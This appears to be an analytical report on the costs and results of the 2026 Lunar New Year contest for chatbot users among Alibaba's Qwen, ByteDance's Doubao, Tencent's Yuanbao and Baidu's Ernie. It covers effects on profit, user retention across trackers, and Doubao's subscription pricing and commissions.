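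ByteDance's decisions in 2026 suggest that other aims mattered more than winning chatbot users. According to 高 and 陈, the company began moving computing resources and attention from consumer products such as Doubao to business services around April, shortly after senior managers visited Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. If ByteDance had been building data centers mainly to win users, it could then have slowed down, but it raised its spending plan for the year. Lv reported that its chief executive, Liang Rubo, had told staff that AI was a bigger opportunity than the personal computer or the web. A company that believes this would probably build data centers with or without a popular free chatbot. The projects in Thailand and Finland have even less to do with winning users in China, although ByteDance could train models there that it later uses in Doubao.

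Closing Doubao would save ByteDance less than 12 billion yuan a year. If the breakdown quoted by 虎嗅网 is roughly right, electricity accounts for 29% of the cost of an answer, so ByteDance would save about 3.5 billion yuan on power. It would still own the chips and have to deduct their cost from its profit. Since it has struggled to get as many chips as it wants, it would probably use them for Volcano Engine's customers or its own researchers, which would raise the electricity bill again.

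## What the contest cost Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

Alibaba made an operating loss of 848 million yuan ($123 million) in the first three months of 2026, when the New Year giveaways took place. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that this was its first operating loss since 2021. In the same quarter of 2025, Alibaba had made an operating profit of 28.5 billion yuan.

The accounts of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are better evidence of what the contest cost than anything insiders have said about ByteDance, because listed companies define their profit measures, break down results by business and explain large changes. But managers write those explanations, and they often name several causes and seldom say how much each one cost.

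### The quarter of the giveaways

Alibaba (2026) judges its businesses by adjusted EBITA, which is close to operating profit but leaves out most share awards, amortization and write-downs of past acquisitions. It includes depreciation on servers. Adjusted EBITA fell by 84%, from 32.6 billion yuan to 5.1 billion.

Two of Alibaba's segments caused the fall. The Chinese e-commerce segment earned 15.7 billion yuan less than a year earlier. "All others", which then included the Qwen app, lost 21.2 billion yuan, 17.7 billion more than a year earlier. Improvements elsewhere, mainly in international shopping and cloud computing, offset about 6 billion yuan of the decline.

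The 21.2 billion yuan covered many other businesses in the segment as well as Qwen. VectorShift, a software company, attributes the larger loss in its summary of the managers' call with investors to the Qwen app and to *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind both the app and the AI products Alibaba sells to businesses.

The quarterly change gives a better idea of what the giveaway cost. The loss in "All others" grew by 11.4 billion yuan from 9.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Estimates of the Qwen campaign's cost run from the 3 billion yuan that Alibaba announced to DataEye's 6 billion. The campaign could explain between a quarter and a half of the increase, if Alibaba recorded all of it in this segment. Model development and the computing needed for millions of new users probably explain much of the rest.

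Alibaba acknowledged that winning chatbot users had cost enough to affect the whole group's *free cash flow*, the cash left from running the business after paying for equipment such as servers. Free cash flow went from an inflow of 3.7 billion yuan a year earlier to an outflow of 17.3 billion. Alibaba attributed the change to "investment in quick commerce, user acquisition of Qwen app" and higher spending on cloud infrastructure.

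Alibaba gave a different explanation for the operating loss, blaming it on investment in "technology businesses, quick commerce and user experiences", the first of which probably includes Qwen. For the full year to March 2026, free cash flow fell by about 120 billion yuan, and Alibaba named only quick commerce and cloud infrastructure as the main causes, so the expense of winning users for Qwen, though large for one quarter, was minor for the year.

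Without the campaign, Alibaba would probably have made a small operating profit, since even the lowest estimate of the cost is more than three times the operating loss. But operating profit fell by 29.3 billion yuan from a year earlier, and the campaign accounts for only 10% to 20% of that drop.

Net profit almost doubled in the same quarter, to 23.5 billion yuan, mainly because Alibaba's investments in other companies had risen in value.

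### What Alibaba spent on marketing

Alibaba's sales and marketing expenses rose to 53.4 billion yuan in the March quarter, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*. That was about 17 billion yuan more than a year earlier, an increase that CIW's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate as operating earnings collapse to zero* (2026) put at 47%.

Most of that money cannot have gone to Qwen's giveaway, which cost 6 billion yuan at most. Alibaba spent even more on marketing in the previous quarter, 71.9 billion yuan, before the giveaway began. That quarter included Singles' Day, China's biggest online shopping event, so some of the difference is seasonal. Alibaba attributed the quarter's increase in marketing spending mainly to "user experiences" in its Chinese e-commerce group.

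An accounting change makes the March figure smaller than it would have been under the old method. Alibaba used to record the subsidies it pays to some merchants who advertise on its marketplaces as marketing expenses, but from the March quarter it deducted them from its revenue from merchants. If a merchant pays Alibaba 100 yuan for advertising and gets 10 yuan back, Alibaba now reports revenue of 90 yuan instead of revenue of 100 and a marketing expense of 10, which leaves its profit unchanged.

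Revenue from merchants rose by 1% under the new method and would have risen by 8% under the old one. The difference implies that Alibaba moved about 5 billion yuan out of marketing expenses, which would otherwise have been about 58 billion. By the same calculation, it moved about 7.5 billion in the June quarter. Reported marketing expenses that quarter fell to 47.6 billion yuan from 53.2 billion a year earlier, but they would have risen slightly under the old method.

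### Separating food delivery from Qwen

Alibaba's profit had collapsed well before the giveaways, mainly because of its contest with Meituan and JD.com over quick commerce. Operating profit fell by 85% in the September quarter of 2025, to 5.4 billion yuan as reported at the time, and by 74% in the December quarter, to 10.6 billion.

Alibaba spent 30 billion to 35 billion yuan on food delivery in the September quarter of 2025 alone, according to 凤凰网's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026). That is at least five times the highest estimate for the Qwen campaign. In the December quarter, Alibaba earned 25.8 billion yuan less than a year earlier, and it listed quick commerce first among the causes.

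The two contests overlapped in February 2026, when Qwen's users ordered free tea and Taobao Flash Sale (called Taobao Instant Commerce in Alibaba's English accounts) delivered much of it. Alibaba's accounts do not show how it divided the cost of those orders between Qwen and quick commerce. It may have charged the vouchers to Qwen and any delivery losses to e-commerce. If Flash Sale lost 3 yuan on delivering each of 200 million orders, for instance, the e-commerce results would include 600 million yuan of the chatbot contest's cost, which is less than 4% of the e-commerce group's fall in profit that quarter.

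The tea orders had no obvious effect on quick-commerce revenue either. It fell slightly, from 20.8 billion yuan in the December quarter to 20.0 billion in the March quarter, while year-on-year growth rose only from 56% to 57%. Alibaba subtracts some subsidies from this revenue, which could hide part of the effect. Many people may also have used Qwen to order drinks they would otherwise have ordered through Alibaba's delivery app.

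### Alibaba's AI losses after the giveaways

In the June quarter, Alibaba moved the Qwen app, the laboratories that develop its models and QwenWork, an AI product for offices, into a new segment called AI Labs and Applications. The segment lost 13.9 billion yuan that quarter, compared with 3.2 billion a year earlier, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). It lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, compared with 3.4 billion a year earlier, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

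These losses can't be compared directly with the 21.2 billion yuan that "All others" lost in the March quarter. The businesses that remained in "All others" lost another 3.3 billion yuan in the June quarter. Alibaba had also moved its Freshippo supermarkets and some of its logistics business into e-commerce, and combined its chip designer, T-Head, with its cloud business. The total loss on AI probably fell after the giveaways, but by less than the difference between 21.2 billion and 13.9 billion yuan.

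Alibaba had stopped giving away free tea, but it was still paying to serve the users it had gained. Its explanation for the larger loss also changed. In both quarters, it attributed the loss to investment in AI capabilities and the higher inference cost of the Qwen app, and did not mention user acquisition.

The accounts do not show how much of the loss came from inference. As a rough comparison, inference for Doubao costs an estimated 12 billion yuan or so a year, or 3 billion a quarter. If Qwen costs a similar amount to run, more than 10 billion yuan of the June quarter's loss came from something else, mainly developing models. Qwen probably has fewer daily users than Doubao, which would lower its costs, but comparing shops and placing an order may use much more computing than answering a simple question.

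The segment's loss shrank by 3.4 billion yuan between the June and September quarters. About a third of the improvement came from higher revenue and the rest from lower costs. The lower costs fit 凤凰网's account, in which Alibaba began 2026 by spending aggressively to make Qwen a gateway, then turned toward selling tokens to businesses, and was investing more selectively by the second quarter.

The next table shows how much each part of the business added to or took away from Alibaba's adjusted profit, compared with the same quarter a year earlier.

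| Quarter ending | E-commerce, including quick commerce | Segment containing Qwen | Everything else | Total change, in billions of yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | −25.8 | −6.6 | +0.9 | −31.5 |
| March 2026 | −15.7 | −17.7 | +6.0 | −27.5 |
| June 2026 | −0.2 | −10.6 | −0.6 | −11.5 |
| September 2026 | +27.5 | −7.1 | +3.1 | +23.6 |

The first two rows use the old segments and the last two use the new ones, in which e-commerce includes Alibaba's international shopping sites and Freshippo. Each row is a fair comparison with the year before, but the first two rows do not cover exactly the same businesses as the last two.

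E-commerce caused most of the fall in the December quarter, and e-commerce and AI contributed similar amounts in the March quarter. By the June quarter, AI caused nearly all of it. Operating profit fell further than adjusted profit that quarter, from 35.0 billion yuan to 15.2 billion, partly because of two charges unrelated to chatbots, a 4.5 billion yuan write-down and a European Commission fine of €550 million.

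### Why Alibaba's profit recovered

Alibaba's operating profit reached 29.1 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. The increase came from e-commerce, where profit improved by 27.5 billion yuan. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* attributes the improvement mainly to much smaller losses in quick commerce. According to 凤凰网, Alibaba had cut its spending on food delivery to about 10 billion yuan a quarter. That was 20 billion to 25 billion less than a year earlier, which accounts for most of the improvement in e-commerce.

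Alibaba's AI segment lost three times as much in that quarter as it had a year earlier. Because the company recovered while those losses were still so large, the contest for chatbot users is unlikely to have been the main cause of its low profits.

The comparison with the most expensive months of the food-delivery contest makes Alibaba's recovery look stronger than it is. The 85% fall in 2025 implies that operating profit was roughly 35 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2024, so Alibaba was still earning less than it had two years before. Quick commerce was still losing money, but Alibaba aims to halve those losses in the next financial year and make a profit there in the year ending March 2029.

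Alibaba's cash flow had not recovered by the September quarter, when it had a free cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan. According to Yicai, the main cause was spending on cloud infrastructure, partly offset by smaller losses at Taobao Flash Sale. Alibaba's cash and other liquid investments had already fallen from 560 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 475 billion at the end of June. In August it sold new shares to raise HK$80 billion, all of which it will use for AI, 饶 reports. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive later in 2028.

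The contest for chatbot users explains only part of this spending. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, and the company said it was building capacity for cloud customers and paying more for chip components. It would need much of this equipment even if it closed the Qwen app.

The equipment is also starting to reduce profit. The gap between Alibaba's adjusted profit before and after depreciation was 11.8 billion yuan in the June quarter, up from 6.9 billion a year earlier. In the March quarter the gap had risen by only about 2 billion, so spending on data centers explains little of the fall in profit during the giveaways.

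### Tencent and Baidu

Tencent's profit, by contrast, rose in 2025 despite its heavy advertising of Yuanbao. Its marketing expenses grew by 5.3 billion yuan that year, and even if Yuanbao had caused the whole increase, that would have been only 0.7% of Tencent's revenue.

The 1 billion yuan that Yuanbao gave away in February 2026 equals about half a day of Tencent's 2025 revenue. Tencent spent far more on chips and data centers. 凤凰网 put its capital expenditure at 65.1 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, above Alibaba's 50.5 billion. If Tencent uses that equipment for five years, the quarter's purchases will reduce its profit by 13 billion yuan a year. Yuanbao will share the equipment with Tencent's games, advertising and cloud customers.

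Baidu's giveaway was the smallest of the three in yuan but the largest relative to revenue. The 500 million yuan it promised was about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 0.1% for Tencent and 0.3% for Alibaba's announced 3 billion. Without its large write-down, Baidu would have made an operating profit of about 10.4 billion yuan that year, and the giveaway equals about 5% of that.

The write-down and the decline in advertising hurt Baidu's results much more, and both came before the giveaway. Chatbots may have contributed to the decline, because someone who asks Doubao a question instead of searching Baidu doesn't see the advertisements beside Baidu's search results. If so, Baidu has lost more to rivals' chatbots than it has spent promoting its own. Its accounts do not separate this effect from other causes, such as advertisers moving to video apps.

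### How much of the fall in profit the contest explains

Alibaba's cost is the easiest of the three to estimate. From October 2025 to June 2026, its e-commerce businesses and the segments containing Qwen together earned about 77 billion yuan less than in the same months a year earlier. E-commerce accounted for 54% of the decline and the segments containing Qwen for 46%.

The contest for chatbot users therefore accounts for less than 46% of the fall, since those segments also paid for maps, office software and models that Alibaba sells to businesses. If the contest cost only the 3 billion yuan that Alibaba announced in gifts, it accounts for 4%. A more realistic estimate is 15 billion yuan over the three quarters, or about 20% of the fall. This combines DataEye's figure of 6 billion for the campaign with 3 billion a quarter for answering Qwen's users, the same as the estimate for Doubao.

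Including advertising for Qwen's November relaunch would raise the figure somewhat. Including model development could raise it much more, depending on how much of that work Alibaba would have done without a consumer app. Alibaba had strong reasons to do most of it anyway, because its cloud business sells access to the same family of models.

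## Whether the users stayed

Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, averaged 5.7 million daily users in January 2026, before its free-tea campaign, according to Shi and Guo's *Monthly App Tracker* (2026). On 7 February, the second day of the campaign, 73.5 million people used it. On 30 September it had 29 million daily users, according to 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026). All three figures come from QuestMobile. By the autumn, Qwen had lost three-fifths of its peak daily audience but still had five times as many daily users as before the campaign.

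### Two counts of the same holiday

AICPB, a site that tracks Chinese chatbots, also estimated daily users over the holiday, and Reuters reported the estimates on 25 February. The table shows them beside QuestMobile's figures. The January averages come from Shi and Guo, analysts at the bank Nomura, and the peaks from Wallstreetcn.

| App | QuestMobile, January average | QuestMobile, peak | AICPB, early February | AICPB, peak |
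|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | about 75 million | 144.5 million (16 February) | about 25 million | more than 100 million (16 February) |
| Qwen | 5.7 million | 73.5 million (7 February) | under 10 million | 30 million (16 February) |
| Yuanbao | about 7 million | 40.5 million (16 February) | 20 million | 50 million (16 February) |

No fixed adjustment would convert QuestMobile's figures into AICPB's. QuestMobile's peak for Qwen is almost two and a half times AICPB's and came nine days earlier. Before the holiday, AICPB counted a third as many Doubao users as QuestMobile. AICPB's figures for Yuanbao are higher than QuestMobile's, although its early February count may include the first days of Tencent's campaign, which began on February 1.

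Reuters did not explain how AICPB counts users. Trackers often watch a sample of phones and scale up the results, so a sample with too few older people or small towns would miss much of a holiday audience. Google's app store does not operate in mainland China, so a tracker that relied on it would miss most Android phones there. Trackers may also differ on whether they count everyone who opens an app or only people who do something in it, which matters when millions of people open an app to check for a voucher.

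Trackers also disagree about what to count as chatbot use. iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) combines use of a company's app, its website and its models through personal programming accounts, while QuestMobile counts stand-alone apps separately. The tracker Xsignal lists two Alibaba apps, one under the Chinese name 千问 and a much smaller one under the English name Qwen.

For Qwen and Doubao, other evidence fits QuestMobile's figures better than AICPB's. Alibaba reported about 20 million orders a day in the first six days of its campaign, and QuestMobile counted 19.7 million people taking part on 7 February. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, about two-thirds of them must have ordered something every day, unless many people ordered more than once. AICPB's starting figure for Doubao is also hard to believe, because people inside ByteDance had put its daily users at 100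 million in December. AICPB found that Doubao's audience had quadrupled by New Year's Eve, while QuestMobile found that it had grown by 72%, from 84 million on 10 February.

AICPB's figure for Yuanbao may be closer to the true number, because it matches Tencent's claim of more than 50 million daily users, reported in Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). But AICPB could have used Tencent's announcement to produce its figure, in which case the match is little evidence that the figure is right.

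Comparisons over time are most reliable when they use a single tracker's figures. Doubao's top ranking is also fairly reliable, because QuestMobile, AICPB and a third data firm, MoonFox, all put it first. They disagree about second place, which went to Qwen in QuestMobile's count and to Yuanbao in the other two.

### The fall after New Year's Eve

All three apps lost daily users after the holiday peak. AICPB found the sharpest fall at Yuanbao and the smallest at Qwen, which still had 22 million daily users on 21 February. QuestMobile's data showed the same order for the size of the falls. Yuanbao fell almost to its pre-campaign level, while Doubao settled somewhat above its earlier level.

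Qwen had 30 million daily users on New Year's Eve and 22 million, or 73% as many, on the 21st, five days later. Both totals include people who used it before the campaign, so 73% is not the retention rate for new users. If Qwen had 10 million daily users at the start, it gained 20 million by New Year's Eve and kept 12 million of that gain, or 60%, five days later. This only approximates retention, because some of the people using Qwen on the 21st may have started after New Year's Eve.

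AICPB attributed Qwen's result to its "practical, everyday use cases" and said Yuanbao had attracted people quickly with cash. This is plausible because someone who has learned to order lunch through a chatbot has a reason to open it again. But Qwen's users could still spend their vouchers until 3 March, and Morgan Stanley warned that this was keeping the user count high. Yuanbao was also giving out cash until 23 February, but Qwen's gift was about 90 times as large. People may have kept opening Qwen because it was more useful or because of the larger gift.

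Time spent in the apps partly supports Morgan Stanley's caution. Qwen's users averaged 7 minutes a day in the week of 2 February and 3 minutes in the week of the 16th, according to Wallstreetcn. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes before the holiday to 8.7. Qwen's short visits suggest that most newcomers were not using it for long conversations or difficult work, though they are not a failure for a shopping service, since people ordering tea want to do it quickly.

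Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, had few new users to keep. The stand-alone Ernie app averaged 0.69 million daily users in February, only about 0.1 million more than in January, according to Shi and Guo. Baidu also gave out red envelopes in its main search app, but that app's daily and weekly users kept falling during the campaign.

### The claim that only 12% stayed

Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* put 30-day retention at 12% to 13% and said that more than 80% of users had stopped using the apps, naming Qwen, Yuanbao and Doubao. It relied on a late-February article in the Epoch Times, a newspaper highly critical of the Chinese government, and credited the numbers to unspecified "industry data".

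Nobody could have measured 30-day retention for those three campaigns by then. Users who joined Yuanbao on 1 February reached their thirtieth day on 3 March, and those who joined Qwen on 6 February reached it on 8 March. Doubao's cash draw started even later. Of the four large campaigns, only Baidu's had lasted 30 days, and Chinascope did not name Baidu.

The 12% may be a forecast or a typical rate from earlier app promotions. It could turn out to be about right for Yuanbao, given how quickly its daily users fell, but it is not evidence of what happened after the holiday.

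### Monthly users from spring to autumn

Counts from later in the year are better evidence because the vouchers had expired by then. The June figures below appeared in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) and QuestMobile's half-year report, although TechNode dates the same numbers to May. The September figures come from 杨.

| Monthly users, QuestMobile | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
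|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million | +10% |
| Qwen | 167 million | 158 million | −5% |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million | −5% |
| All stand-alone AI apps | 499 million | 546 million | +9% |

Doubao pulled further ahead after the giveaways. In March it had roughly twice as many monthly users as the second-largest app, according to *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026). It had 2.3 times as many as Qwen in June and 2.7 times as many in September.

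Qwen kept much of its monthly audience but did not add to it. QuestMobile counted 165 million people using Qwen in the week of 9 February, so its February total must have been at least that high. In September it had 158 million monthly users, so it had either lost some of the people the tea brought in or replaced some of them with others.

The monthly figures for Yuanbao are less complete. Tencent claimed 114 million monthly users during the holiday, while QuestMobile had counted 33 million the previous September. Yuanbao was outside the top three in September 2026, so it had fewer than 123 million by QuestMobile's count. Beijing News reported Xsignal data showing that Yuanbao lost monthly users in both July and August. Tencent had therefore not turned its holiday surge into steady growth, although Yuanbao may still have had more monthly users than a year before.

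It is also unclear how much Doubao grew after the holiday, because Xsignal's and QuestMobile's figures differ. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reported that Xsignal had put Doubao above 500 million monthly users for five months in a row, with growth of only 0.17% in July, when it reached 529 million. QuestMobile's June count was much lower but showed Doubao still growing. Xsignal's June counts for Qwen and DeepSeek, worked back from the July figures, were also higher than QuestMobile's, by about a quarter.

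Some of these users joined in months other than February, and some of those who stayed were prompted to. In the first half of 2026, Qwen accounted for 35.9% of display advertising by the ten biggest advertisers among AI apps and Yuanbao for 32.8%, according to 杨's *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (2026). Doubao's share was at most 31.3%, not counting the help it gets from Douyin.

The audience for stand-alone AI apps grew by 82% in the year to September, but the giveaways were probably not the main cause. QuestMobile placed the steepest growth in the second quarter, after the giveaways had ended. Growth driven mainly by the gifts should have been steepest in the first quarter. Some people may have tried a chatbot at New Year and made it a habit in May, but the totals cannot show how many.

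### How often people use each app

Monthly counts flatter Qwen, because many of its users open it only occasionally. QuestMobile also estimates how many times the average user opened each app in September, and 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位* (2026) gives the results for the main chatbots:

| App | Uses per person in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 |
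| Kimi | 26.2 |
| Qwen | under 20 |
| Ernie | under 20 |

Doubao had 181 million daily users on 30 September, or 43% of its monthly users, while Qwen had 29 million, or 18%. If that day was typical, the average Doubao user opened the app on about 13 days of the month and the average Qwen user on five or six.

Multiplying users by uses per user gives Doubao about 30 billion uses in September, or 63% of the total for all stand-alone AI apps. Qwen had more than a third as many monthly users as Doubao but less than 7% of all uses. These figures may understate Qwen's value to Alibaba, since a plane ticket purchase can be worth more to the company than ten questions about homework, and people order things less often than they ask questions. But Alibaba wanted Qwen to be a gateway to daily life, and it is not yet one, because people open it on only five or six days a month.

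Yuanbao's result complicates AICPB's explanation. Yuanbao's remaining users opened it about twice as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen, even though Tencent had attracted people with cash and Alibaba with practical tasks. The people who wanted only the cash had probably left, which would have raised Yuanbao's average.

Many people also use more than one chatbot. The monthly user counts of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek added up to 700 million in September, but all stand-alone AI apps together had only 546 million different users, so at least 77 million people must have used two or three of the leading apps. A company can count someone as a retained user even if that person asks most of their questions on another app. One delivery driver, for example, told Michigan Public that he had taken Qwen's tea and gone back to Doubao.

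### DeepSeek as a comparison

DeepSeek offers a rough test of what happens without gifts. It did not run a large holiday giveaway, and Zhu describes its part in promotional campaigns as limited. Its monthly users barely grew between January and March, while Qwen gained more users than any other app.

In the year to September 2026, DeepSeek's monthly users fell by 15%, from 145 million to 123 million, while the market grew by 82%. This seems to support spending money on users, but DeepSeek's uses per person rose by 5.8% between June and September. That roughly offset the loss of users over those months, so total uses hardly changed. The people who left were probably light users. At Doubao, uses per person fell by 6.1% over the same months as its audience grew, and total uses rose by only about 3%.

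DeepSeek is an imperfect comparison, because it differs from its rivals in more than its marketing. It has no shopping or video app to send people to its chatbot, and Tencent offers DeepSeek's models inside Yuanbao. Unlike Alibaba and ByteDance, DeepSeek also released no major new model during the holiday.

A new model can attract many users. Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, gained about 16 million monthly users in July, an increase of 62%, after Moonshot released its K3 model. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July to save computing power for existing ones, 杜 and 罗 report. In the same month, Xsignal recorded falls in users of 15% for Qwen and 16% for DeepSeek. School holidays may explain part of those falls, since ByteDance's homework app lost 40% of its users in July, but Kimi grew despite the holidays.

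### What each lasting user cost

The cost of a lasting user is the cost of attracting one person divided by the share who stay. If Alibaba spends 25 yuan on a voucher and half the recipients stay, each lasting user costs 50 yuan. If only 12% stay, the cost is about 208 yuan.

Many people used more than one voucher, and buyers placed an average of about one and a half orders each. If every order used a full voucher, each buyer cost about 38 yuan, and each user who stayed would cost 77 yuan at 50% retention and about 320 yuan at 12%.

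Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan and claimed 114 million monthly users, or about 9 yuan per user. It would need to keep only about 18% of them to match Alibaba's cost of 50 yuan per lasting user.

Alibaba's retention rate is unknown, but its budget and its gain in users allow a different estimate. Its campaign cost between 3 billion and 6 billion yuan. The starting number of monthly users is uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen app had more than 30 million in December, within weeks of its relaunch, and the Asia Society put the figure above 100 million just before the holiday. The higher figure does not fit QuestMobile's data, in which Qwen averaged 17 million weekly users early in the year. Even if nobody had used it in more than one week, the monthly total would have been only about 75 million.

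| Gain by September 2026 | Cost per added user if the campaign cost 3 billion yuan | If it cost 6 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million monthly users (from 30 million) | 23 yuan | 47 yuan |
| 58 million monthly users (from 100 million) | 52 yuan | 103 yuan |
| 23 million daily users (from 5.7 million) | about 130 yuan | about 260 yuan |

The last row is the most useful because both user counts come from QuestMobile and daily users are more likely to have formed a habit. Baidu's 2019 red envelopes look cheap beside it, at 26 to 50 yuan per added daily user, although that comparison covers only the first weeks after the holiday.

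All the amounts in the table are probably too low, since they credit the giveaway with everyone Qwen gained by September. Alibaba also advertised heavily and improved the app, and the market was growing fast. If the giveaway accounted for half the gain in daily users, each user it added cost 260 to 520 yuan. But some of the money also generated ordinary sales for Taobao Flash Sale, and a strict calculation would subtract Alibaba's earnings on them.

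Baidu got the least for its money in 2026. Ernie's own app gained 100,000 daily users in February. If those were the only users Baidu's 500 million yuan brought in, each cost about 5,000 yuan, without accounting for any who left afterward.

### Whether the contest is nearly over

On 3 November 2026, QuestMobile said the fight to become users' gateway to AI was nearly over. It thought companies had moved from trying to gain as many users as possible to competing for frequent use, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声* (2026). It saw two kinds of winner: stand-alone apps that can complete a task themselves and assistants built into a phone's operating system.

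Doubao's lead supports the first half of that judgment. By September it had more monthly users than Qwen and DeepSeek combined, and its users opened it more often than those of any other chatbot QuestMobile listed. Another free-tea promotion would probably not close that gap.

QuestMobile went further in its October report, arguing that daily habits make switching permanently harder. The evidence for this is weak. Tens of millions of people already have a second chatbot installed, and Kimi's growth in July shows how quickly a better model can attract them. Doubao's users were also opening it less often than in June.

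Doubao's rivals as a gateway for users also include AI built into phones and other apps, which rankings of stand-alone apps leave out. QuestMobile counted 783 million monthly users of AI features from phone makers and 639 million users of AI inside other apps. Tencent can offer an assistant inside WeChat without persuading anyone to open Yuanbao, and Alibaba can do the same in Alipay.

The companies have also begun to compete over AI for office work. The number of people using such apps rose by about 60% in August, to 21 million, by Xsignal's count, according to Beijing News. Tencent's WorkBuddy grew by 73% that month, while Baidu's office assistant tripled its users and Alibaba's quadrupled. The average user of Baidu's assistant opened it fewer than five times in the month and spent two and a half minutes in it.

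## How the companies are trying to earn money from their users

In February 2026, while people were still spending their New Year vouchers, The Information's *China's AI Giveaway War* (2026) observed that China's large technology companies had not yet found a way to get people to pay for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money too, but they were at least trying to become profitable.

A Chinese company that starts charging for its chatbot risks losing users to a free one. When ByteDance introduced paid plans for Doubao in June, the basic functions of Qwen and Yuanbao were still free, according to 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？* A better model might justify a price, but 虎嗅网's *办公AI江湖* (2026) reported that the underlying models of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance score close to one another. In 晚点LatePost's *字节阿里腾讯要为AI办公打10亿元广告，一线销售还在等订单* (2026), one salesperson said that a lead in any single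 feature rarely lasts six months.

Few people pay for this kind of software. According to 虎嗅网, about 6.8% of users pay for WPS, a Chinese office suite, and 3.3% pay for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The Copilot figure suggests that users outside China are also reluctant to pay.

### Doubao's paid plans

ByteDance began charging for a professional version of Doubao on 24 June 2026, almost three years after releasing the app. 每日经济新闻's *豆包专业版采用三级阶梯定价方案，最高一年6000元* (2026) gives the prices:

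| Plan | Price per month | Allowance for expert mode and office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | basic |
| Standard | 68 yuan | at least 5 times the free allowance |
| Enhanced | 200 yuan | 4 times the standard allowance |
| Premium | 500 yuan | 10 times the standard allowance |

The standard plan costs 68 yuan a month, half the price of ChatGPT Plus, but Kimi's cheapest plan costs 49 yuan. University students can have the standard plan for 38 yuan a month for up to six months. Heavy users also get a discount, since both of the more expensive plans work out at 50 yuan for the amount of use the standard plan allows, about a quarter less.

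Subscribers get a stronger model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, which can operate their computer and browser, run tasks on a schedule, and produce documents and websites. 龙 reports that Morgan Stanley thought the standard price was aimed at creators and office workers, who are a small part of Doubao's audience.

ByteDance promised that free users would keep their existing functions and continue to receive new models. 凤凰网财经 asked in *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026) what would count as a basic function in the future. ByteDance could keep its promise and still reserve most new functions for subscribers.

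DoNews' *豆包专业版上线* (2026) argued that the generous free version helps ByteDance improve its model, because more users expose it to more real problems, and that a better model attracts still more users. But ByteDance had the largest audience in China and still fell behind several domestic rivals in programming and agent tasks during the summer, according to 董. Its refusal to train on American models' answers may explain some of that gap.

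ByteDance has not published the number of subscribers to these plans.

### How much each user would have to bring in

Before the paid plans began, Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mainly from shopping commissions, according to media reports cited in 每日经济新闻's *豆包抢成交，千问造“铲子”* (2026). ByteDance did not respond to the figure. These earnings come to less than 2 yuan a year for each of Doubao's 200 million daily users. The lowest estimate of the cost of answering them is about 33 million yuan a day, or 60 yuan per user a year.

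The next example asks how many people would have to subscribe to close that gap. It makes these assumptions:

- Doubao has 200 million daily users, and each free user costs 60 yuan a year in computing.
- A subscriber pays 68 yuan a month all year, or 816 yuan.
- A subscriber uses five times as much computing as a free user, in line with the larger allowance, and so costs 300 yuan.
- Doubao has no other income, and the costs of staff, marketing and training new models are left out.

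Doubao would have 516 yuan left from each subscriber after computing costs, enough to pay for eight to nine free users. To break even, it would need about 10.4% of its users, or 21 million people, to subscribe. At Copilot's subscription rate of 3.3%, Doubao would lose about 8.2 billion yuan a year. At WPS's rate of 6.8%, it would lose 4.2 billion.

Doubling Doubao's audience to 400 million would not help, because it would still need 10.4% of its users, or 42 million people, to subscribe. If only 3.3% paid, its loss would double. Growth leads to a profit only if it also lowers the cost of each answer or raises the share of users who pay.

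The result depends heavily on the cost of computing:

| Yearly cost of a free user | Left from each subscriber | Share of users who must subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| 42 yuan | 606 yuan | 6.5% |
| 60 yuan | 516 yuan | 10.4% |
| 120 yuan | 216 yuan | 36% |
| 237 yuan | a loss of 369 yuan | no share is enough |

The last row corresponds to the lower of the two brokerage estimates, 130 million yuan a day. If that estimate is right and subscribers use five times as much, ByteDance loses money on every standard subscription. The first row shows the effect of another efficiency gain as large as that of Doubao 2.0, which raised inference efficiency by 43%, according to 龙. The cost of the same answers would fall by 30%, to 42 yuan, and the required share would be slightly below the share of WPS users who pay. But people may use up the savings by asking for longer tasks and more videos.

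### Commissions on hotels and meals

Doubao can also earn money from people who never subscribe. ByteDance tested shopping in the app in March 2026, and by late May users could buy restaurant deals and cinema tickets without switching to Douyin, according to headlines collected by DoNews. On 10 August Douyin's local-services business began treating Doubao as a separate sales channel with its own fees.

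When someone books a hotel through Doubao, the hotel pays about 12% of the price, made up of an 11.4% service fee and 0.6% for handling the payment. The rate on Douyin is 8%. For some other services, such as maternity care, the Doubao rate reaches 18%, according to ITBear's *豆包AI推荐开启佣金收费模式，商业化与中立性如何平衡？* (2026).

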